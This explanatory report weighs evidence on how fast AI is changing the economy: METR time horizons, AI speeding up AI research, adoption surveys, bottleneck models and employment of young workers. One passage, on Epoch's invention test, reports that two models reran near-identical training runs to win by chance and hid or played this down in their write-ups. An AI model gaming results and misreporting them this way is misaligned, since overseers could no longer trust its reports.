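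But more computing power is only an input. The best-known measure of what models can do with it is METR's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as how long people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, and it fails at about half of such tasks.

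At the start of 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put the new model's horizon at about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published its latest results on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with three- or fourfold from 2019 to 2025, when by Cotra's account the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. If the new rate held, models would go from week-long tasks to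 tasks of a working year in under two years.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their lengths. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks and METR had often only estimated how long those take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the variation in how fast people work would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon would become 17 hours or 92.

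Another problem, Fithian argues, is that tenfold increases in task length are not all equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for a model. This weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part, since current models are far past that range.

The more serious objection is that AI may improve very quickly at writing a program and much more slowly at deciding which program a client needs. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries repeatedly and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none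 of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports these results, along with a comment from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

### AI uses networks and devices that already exist

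The management researcher Andrew McAfee expects generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to affect the economy sooner than steam or electricity did. His first reason is that it reached people who already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, whereas electrification required power stations, cables and motors. His second is that people can give it instructions in ordinary language.

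Early figures support McAfee on how quickly people first try AI. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But generative AI was used for just 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, uses this contrast to argue that adoption happens at human speed. A personal computer was also expensive, so someone who bought one in 1984 probably intended to use it, whereas trying a chatbot is free. The AI figures are from August 2024, and use has grown since, but the gap between trying a technology and relying on it is still the right thing to measure.

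American factories could get electric motors decades before most reorganised around them, so slow delivery was not the main cause of delay in the past either. The internet removes the wait for equipment but does not change a firm's procedures, contracts or habits.

### Agents may spare firms some reorganisation

Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent that reads the same documents and uses the same software as an employee might fit into a firm as it is. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that weighs the case for a slow transition, suggests that people who expect a fast one would likely reply that AI may adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure jobs around them.

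The best examples come from programming. In July 2026 the software engineer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 19 days to read it. The engineer therefore can't have checked the work line by line, and must have relied on automatic tests for much of the checking.

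The rewrite was an unusually favourable case because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and a computer could compare the two. Few tasks in a hospital or a sales department have an existing correct result to check against. Anthropic also owns Bun, so the project had better access to expertise in the model than an ordinary firm would.

Models do worse on ordinary assignments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

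A model that could do every task in a job might still not replace the worker. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Narayanan points out that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this growth does not seem to depend on radiologists being better than AI at anything. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

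New firms could weaken this objection. A company founded around AI agents has no old procedures to protect, just as someone building a new mill in 1900 could choose electricity from the start. *Lab vs. Life* mentions three kinds of early adopter that might outcompete more cautious rivals: start-ups, lightly regulated countries, and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. But electric mills also spread partly through new construction, and that took decades. The outcome depends on how quickly new firms can take customers from old ones.

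### AI may speed up AI research

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, better models could help produce still better ones, and progress would accelerate. In his keynote, Korinek calls the start of this process a tipping point. Computers have long helped engineers design computer chips, so the idea has a precedent, but the engineers still did most of the thinking.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's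 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

Outsiders can't check the core of this finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also thought that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

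A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in the speed of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A simplified version with invented numbers runs as follows:

1. Suppose progress used to be two units a year, one from larger training runs and one from better methods.
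2. Progress doubles to four units while training runs grow as before. Better methods must now supply three units, or three times as much.
3. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, tripling the results with the same computing power takes nine times the labour, because output rises only with the square root of labour.

Cotra's own range at the last step is four to nine times. The estimate then rises to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

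The same calculation supports the main objection. A tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress, because experiments still need computing power and somebody has to build the data centres. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*), who has written with Korinek on whether automated AI research could produce explosive growth, thinks a twofold speed-up already rules out the strongest versions of this objection, some of which economists have endorsed. But he thinks a shortage of computing power is still plausible later on. According to Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

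Speeding up researchers is also different from replacing them, and a test by Epoch AI shows how large the gap still was in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

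Sol's gain was 15 percent of the human technique's, adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, and they hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups. A researcher who used them would have to check everything, which would use up some of the time saved.

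Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data still did not fully solve the task, so they had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. Epoch has so far compared AI with only one human invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. METR (2026) judged a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

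Some forecasters expect that soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, so the forecast would be considerably weaker if that estimate is too high. The forecast also concerns progress in AI's capabilities rather than changes in the economy.

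### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They argue that AI has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit.

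Invention, the development of new methods and more capable models, comes first. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the paper list herding as one limit on it, because researchers crowd into the same few ideas. A deeper limit is that some knowledge comes only from use. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took two decades, because developers had to test each version on real roads before they could improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most valuable work resembles driving more than chess. Even with AI, finding out whether a drug works would still take patients and time, and societies will limit how much anyone can speed up experiments on people.

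Turning a model into a product has separate difficulties. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. A product also has to work nearly every time. The medical software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

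Diffusion is the slowest stage. People have to learn to use the product, firms have to reorganise, and legislatures and courts have to settle who is responsible when it fails. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion trails product development by decades. The stages also affect one another, so slow diffusion would slow invention by giving developers less experience to learn from.

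The evidence from 2026 counts against part of this. Coding and AI research have advanced rapidly without the rest of the economy first adopting each generation of models. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, which is hard to defend after projects like the Bun rewrite. But both fields have many tasks whose results can be checked, so a limit on invention should be weakest there. Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about products and diffusion have held up better, and they would have predicted the poor results on METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's office work.

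The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion but says much less about AI itself. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, describes the late 1990s, when many people said the internet had made the old rules of economics obsolete. Economists who knew the history of steam and electricity replied that firms would first have to reorganise and invest in whatever else the new technology needed. Hanson thinks they were basically right, and that the internet took much longer to have large effects than enthusiasts had promised. In reply to McAfee, he says that making AI economically useful takes far more than language skills and an internet connection, and that many firms have found it hard.

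Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and admits he believed the hype of that period. He says he now follows the technical details less closely and that his forecast doesn't depend on them. Excitement about the latest model therefore doesn't affect his conclusion, but no technical result could change it either. His argument depends on the assumption that AI is comparable to steam, electricity and the internet. Korinek's central claim is that AI is different because none of those technologies could replace human thought in general, so repeating the historical record doesn't answer him.

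### Bottlenecks and weak links

Both sides can agree that when AI automates part of a job, the remaining part limits how much output can rise. Suppose a surveyor spends half of each working day inspecting houses and half writing reports. If AI writes the reports instantly but can't help with the inspections, the surveyor can inspect houses all day and complete twice as many surveys. A better report-writing AI could not raise the number further, because writing already takes no time.

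If AI instantly does the tasks that take up a share *p* of working time and leaves the rest unchanged, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *p*) times its old level. When *p* is one half, output can at most double. If AI made the reports ten times faster instead of instant, each survey would take 55 percent of its old time, and output would rise to about 1.8 times its old level. Making the reports instant therefore adds little more as long as the inspections stay slow.

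The formula allows much larger gains when *p* is large. Automating tasks that take 90 percent of the time allows ten times the output, and 99 percent allows a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. An economy could therefore have impressive AI for years with modest results, then change rapidly once AI could do almost everything.

The limit also depends on the process staying the same. A surveying firm might ask homeowners to film their own houses, which would shorten the inspections as well. Customers also might not want twice as many surveys, in which case the firm would employ fewer surveyors and total output would rise by less.

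Charles Jones applies this reasoning to whole economies. He calls the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If tasks that account for 2 percent of all spending became free and unlimited, and other tasks could not easily replace the slow ones, total output would rise by only about 2 percent, since 1/0.98 is about 1.02. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti add weak links to a model of growth in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. In the model, growth speeds up slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

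Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to the history of automation, so its results partly reflect the slow pace of the past. Someone who thinks AI will take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did would use different numbers and get faster change. The model shows clearly that very productive machines don't by themselves cause explosive growth while people still do some essential tasks. Korinek's keynote also describes "human touch" as a bottleneck that would remain even after machines could do everything else. The dispute is mainly about how many tasks will stay slow, and for how long.

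### What would tell the two accounts apart

Hanson proposes watching economic growth and the share of people in the workforce. These are the right final tests, but other signs should appear sooner. Both measures respond late, and official figures may miss early gains because of the productivity J-curve.

| What to watch | If AI breaks the historical pattern | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
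| METR's judgement tasks | Models soon design tests that METR's staff would use | Models keep improving mainly where a computer can check the answer |
| Epoch's invention test | New models match human techniques they have never seen | Models do well mainly when they already know the technique |
| Speed of AI research | The speed-up grows well past twofold without a matching rise in computing power | It stays near twofold or fades as experiments become the bottleneck |
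| Agents in ordinary firms | Existing firms gain within a year or two, with little redesign | Gains go mostly to new firms and to those that reorganise |
| Hospitals, courts and other cautious users | The gap between a proven ability and routine use shrinks to months | The gap stays at years or decades |
| Growth and workforce participation | Clear departures from trend by about 2030 | Little visible change until well into the 2030s or later |

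The first three rows concern capability progress. Success there would show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the limits on invention, but they could still be right about the economy, because their limits on products and diffusion could still hold.

The rows on ordinary firms and cautious users distinguish the accounts more clearly. The useful measurement is how long most employers take to let a model do a job once it can do it reliably. If that time is short in law or medicine, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of the greatest resistance, that would be strong evidence against their argument. If it stays long there while software firms change within months, the average growth rate will be a poor guide to how long any particular worker has to adapt.

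## Are people and firms taking up AI faster than they took up computers and the internet?

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers (PCs) or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. The lead is widest outside work. At work, AI use began at about the same pace as PC use and has since pulled ahead, but workers still use AI for only about 6 percent of their hours.

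### The comparison with the PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. The three economists surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024. They based their questions on the government's Current Population Survey so that the answers would be comparable. In October 1984, interviewers for that survey had asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Bick and colleagues explained what generative AI is, gave examples such as ChatGPT, and asked workers who had heard of it, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Both surveys also included a question about use elsewhere.

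They counted the PC's age from August 1981, when IBM released its first PC. They counted the internet's from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic, and generative AI's from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Technology | Years since launch | All users | Users at work | Users outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
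| Generative AI, 2024 | 2 | 40% | 27% | 34% |
| PC, 1984 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Internet, 1997 | 2 | 20% | no separate figure | no separate figure |

AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. In 2024, 34 percent of respondents said they used AI outside their jobs, compared with 5 percent who said in 1984 that they used a computer at home. The 1984 question left out use in places other than home and work, but hardly anyone then had a computer they could carry around, so the difference in wording explains little of the gap.

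People who join online survey panels may also be more likely than others to try AI. To check for this, Bick and colleagues compared the online survey with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by post, including some without internet access. In the Pew survey, 27 percent of working-age adults had tried ChatGPT by February 2024, close to the 29 percent who reported using it in the online survey later that year.

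The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* revises the economists' estimate of overall use in late 2024 by five points, to 45 percent. It also describes uptake at work as faster than the PC's, where the working paper had called it equally fast. The five-point revision is several times the sampling error in a survey of this size, so a two-point gap between AI and the PC at work was always weak evidence of a difference.

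Newer data make the difference in workplace use much clearer. A government survey found that 25 percent of workers used computers 38 months after the IBM PC went on sale. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, 36 months after ChatGPT's release. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that overall use had reached 54.6 percent by then.

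By May 2026, 45 percent of workers and 62 percent of adults under 65 were using generative AI, according to the latest survey figures in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). AI reached 60 percent in three and a half years, compared with about seven for the internet, counting from 1995.

### How the starting date changes the result

Bick and colleagues wanted to start each count at the first mass-market product, and they treated sales of a million as one sign of a mass market. In a summary for the St. Louis Fed, also titled *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they noted that the IBM PC sold more than a million units and that ChatGPT was the first generative AI model to eventually sell a million subscriptions. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They also acknowledged that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and starting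 the count then would make the PC's early uptake slower.

Computers and AI were both in commercial use long before they reached a mass market. General Electric began running its payroll on a UNIVAC computer in 1954, and banks began using neural networks to detect card fraud around 1992. Surveys found at least a quarter of workers using computers in 1984 and generative AI in 2024. The table below shows the time from various starting dates to those surveys.

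| | AI from ChatGPT, 2022: 2 years | AI from fraud detection, 1992: 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Computers from the IBM PC, 1981: 3 years** | AI faster by 1 year | Computers faster by 29 years |
| **Computers from the Apple II, 1977: 7 years** | AI faster by 5 years | Computers faster by 25 years |
| **Computers from UNIVAC, 1954: 30 years** | AI faster by 28 years | Computers faster by 2 years |

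The gap between AI and computers looks largest when the two are counted from different stages of development. Counting AI from 2022 and computers from 1954 compares a free website with a machine that cost about a million dollars. AI has a small lead if both are counted from a mass-market product, and the two are practically tied if both are counted from early business use, since the dates are rough.

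The survey questions also differed in scope, so the 32 years in the table are a maximum. The 1984 question covered any computer, including a terminal connected to a mainframe, while the 2024 question covered only generative AI. A bank clerk whose screen flagged suspicious payments would have counted as a computer user in 1984 but not as an AI user in 2024. If surveys had asked about every kind of machine learning, they might have found a quarter of workers using it many years earlier, because email programs were already filtering spam with it in the early 2000s.

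The comparison from 1981 understates AI's lead over the PC. Some of the 25 percent who used a computer at work in 1984 were using older kinds of machine, so the share using a PC must have been lower.

Korinek's claim is about adjustment time, so the best starting date is when the people affected could first have seen the change coming. A secretary in 1992 could hardly have guessed from a bank's fraud filter that software would one day draft letters, so 2022 is the fairer date for most office workers. AI researchers and large technology firms had more warning.

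### How many people and firms use AI in late 2026

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Other organisations survey different groups and ask different questions. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks how often employees use AI, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked only about chatbots, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* includes a question about profit.

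| Source | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | businesses that use AI | 25% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | employees who use it daily | 16% |
| St. Louis Fed, May 2026 | workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45% |
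| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | employed adults who use chatbots for work tasks | 38% |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

McKinsey's share is higher than the Census share of businesses that use AI at all, so the two must cover very different sets of companies. The trend in McKinsey's share is more informative than its level. The share stayed flat while workers' use of AI kept rising.

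Firm size explains part of the gap between the share of firms that use AI and the share of workers who do. A town might have nine firms of ten people each and one firm of 410. If only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it, then 10 percent of firms use AI, 41 percent of workers use it, and 82 percent of workers have an employer that uses it.

American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. About 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. Allen found that 18 percent of firms in the Census survey used AI at the end of 2025. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used it. Allen attributed much of the difference to firm size.

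Firm size can explain only part of the gap, though. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. When they weighted firms by employment, the share using AI rose from 18 to 32 percent. Most of the remaining gap, from 32 to 78 percent, must have other causes. Allen suggests some possible causes, including pressure on executives to say that their firms use AI, and the possibility that firms answering the Census Bureau report only substantial use.

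Part of the measured rise in business use of AI comes from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. Until October 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the measured share jumped from about 10 to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses the old question had missed, such as marketing and administration. Comparing the 7 percent of early 2025 with the 25 percent of late 2026 therefore overstates the growth. Under the new wording, the share rose from about 18 to 25 percent in a year.

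Daily use of AI at work is still much rarer than occasional use, but it is growing faster. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, an earlier Gallup report, found that in August 2025, 45 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10 percent used it daily. Over the following year, the share using it at all grew by about a fifth and the share using it daily by three-fifths.

Surveys disagree on whether workers' use of generative AI for their jobs is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares several of them. Hartley and colleagues reported a fall, while both Gallup and Bick and colleagues found that use kept rising towards half of all workers. The steady rise in those two sources is good evidence of growth, but an exact rate from any one survey is less reliable.

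### How deeply workers use it

Anthropic (2025) calls the speed of AI's adoption "unprecedented" and attributes it to AI's ease of use and its availability on existing devices, much as McAfee does. The explanation is plausible, but the company has an interest in the conclusion. Its main figure for the United States, 40 percent of employees using AI at work, matches Gallup's figure for the second quarter of 2025, which includes people who used it only a few times a year.

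Because anyone can try a chatbot for free, hours of use are a better guide to economic change than the number of users. Bick and colleagues also asked how long workers used AI and how much time it saved them.

The share of workers who had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports both figures and concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily.

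Dividing hours of AI use by the number of users suggests that use per user has grown only slightly. In 2024, people who used AI in a given week used it for roughly 15 percent of their working time, and in 2026 for about 16 percent. Most of the growth in hours came from new users.

AI saved a larger share of total working time in 2026 than in late 2024, but the saving per weekly user barely changed. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming used respondents' estimates of how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The total saving was 1.4 percent of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The later figure equals about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. About 26 percent of workers used AI weekly in late 2024, so each of them saved about 5.4 percent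 of their time on average. By 2026 the saving per weekly user was 5.5 percent.

These figures rely on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and the averages may hide some progress. If new users save little time at first, they pull the average down even as experienced users save more each year. The St. Louis Fed column, which draws on nearly 14,000 workers, found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks. That supports the idea that workers need time to learn what AI is good for.

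In the same data, at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but less than 3 percent of individual tasks are ones where at least half of the workers who do them use AI. An occupation's suitability for AI explains only part of how many of its workers use it. Based on researchers' ratings of suitability, 61 percent of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8 percent did. Bick and colleagues think privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit AI use in jobs with sensitive records. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers reported using AI, about twice the predicted share.

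In May 2026, Gallup surveyed employees whose organisations had introduced AI. Sixty-five percent said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organisation. Some of the rest may have agreed less strongly or noticed smaller changes. Still, this pattern resembles the early years of the electric motor, when factories saved some coal but kept their old layout.

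Forecasts of deeper AI use depend heavily on how one extends the trend. The share of working hours that involve AI will reach a quarter in about 2041 if it keeps growing by about 1.3 percentage points a year, but in about 2032 if it keeps growing by 28 percent a year. Both growth rates fit the same two data points equally well.

AI agents could make hours of use a poor measure before then. Bick and colleagues ask workers how much time they spend using AI. An engineer who gives an agent a task in the evening and reads the result the next morning might report half an hour, even if the agent worked all night. Time saved should capture this better, but the highest answer respondents can choose is "more than 4 additional hours" a week, so a worker who saves twenty hours gives the same answer as one who saves five.

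## Have jobs and productivity changed faster than in earlier transitions?

Americans have adopted generative AI quickly, but the economy as a whole has not clearly changed faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of computers and the internet. Productivity growth is only slightly above its long-run average, and unemployment is low. The main exception is young workers in jobs with many tasks AI can do. Their employment has fallen well behind that of other young workers, though economists disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused.

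### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab tracks the occupational mix, the share of all workers employed in each occupation. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee published its first comparison on 1 October 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. They compared how far the American mix had moved in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how far it had moved in similar periods after computers and the internet arrived.

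Their measure is a dissimilarity index, which equals half the sum of the changes in every occupation's share, ignoring minus signs. If *s* is an occupation's share of all workers, the index is ½ Σ |*s*(end) − *s*(start)|. Here it is for an invented economy with three occupations:

| Occupation | Share at start | Share at end | Change, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
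| Drivers | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| Nurses | 20% | 23% | 3 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 8 points |

The index is half of 8, or 4 points. Halving avoids double counting, because the four points that clerks lost are the four that drivers and nurses gained. At least 4 percent of workers would have to switch occupation to turn the old mix into the new one. In the United States, the index moved by about 7 points from 1996 to 2002, as the internet spread, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures.

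The Yale researchers found that the mix of jobs had changed slightly faster after ChatGPT than after computers or the internet. But the faster change began before ChatGPT came out, so AI may not be the main cause. They also found that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that ChatGPT could speed up considerably, had stayed steady. People who had lost their jobs were no more likely than before to come from exposed occupations. The researchers summarised these results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*.

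The June 2026 update reached much the same conclusion. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, change was somewhat sharper in the months after AI's launch than after earlier launches, but still similar to past transitions. The lab again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

This is evidence against a large shift between occupations so far. It is much weaker evidence about how long the transition will take, because computers and the internet also changed the mix of occupations little at first. An economy three years into a forty-year transition could have the same index as one three years into a ten-year transition.

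The index also leaves out some kinds of change. If every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs, each occupation's share would stay the same and the index would be zero. It would also be zero if accounting firms stopped hiring graduates and kept their older accountants. The researchers acknowledge that their method could miss a small fire on the stove, though it "would clearly detect if the house was burning down".

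### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists can look for smaller changes in payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the statement's organisers, and the Stanford economists Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen obtained such records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. They published the first version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025.

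For the latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of individual tasks, and divided them into five groups. They compared employment growth since November 2022 across these groups, separately for each age range.

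Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there are now about 89 in exposed jobs and 110 in the rest. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, the economists say young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

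The first version had reported a 13 percent relative decline, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16 percent that November. Those estimates adjusted for events that affected whole firms, while the 19 percent figure comes from a simple comparison without that adjustment. The gap by that simple comparison was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months, rather than the six implied by comparing 19 percent with 13 percent.

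The same revision found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and it grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among the young workers in those two groups amounts to at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample, too little to affect the Yale index much.

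The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which workers leave their jobs has fallen in both exposed and less exposed occupations since 2022. Layoff counts therefore miss most of the change, since they don't include graduates who never got a first job.

The economists also examined how people use AI, based on Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks to the model. Employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, a typical difference between occupations. For workers over 40, the difference was less than a point. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

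The age difference may be because AI is better at textbook knowledge than at knowledge people gain through practice. A new accountant has mostly textbook knowledge, while a senior one also knows which clients tend to forget invoices. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, but the pattern is not statistically significant once the economists account for how many workers have degrees.

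### Could something other than AI explain the gap?

The economists describe their results as facts about employment and don't claim that AI caused them. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and many offices had moved to remote work. Any of these could have hurt young office workers around the time ChatGPT appeared.

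To test some of these explanations, the economists compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones that were similar in other ways. The table shows the gap in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It covers only firms that have been in the data since 2018, which is partly why the first figure is 18 points instead of 19 percent.

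| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| How often employers offer remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates seem unlikely to explain much of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of how higher rates affected office work.

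The technology slump alone is also a poor explanation. The estimate barely changed when the economists excluded computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they excluded technology firms.

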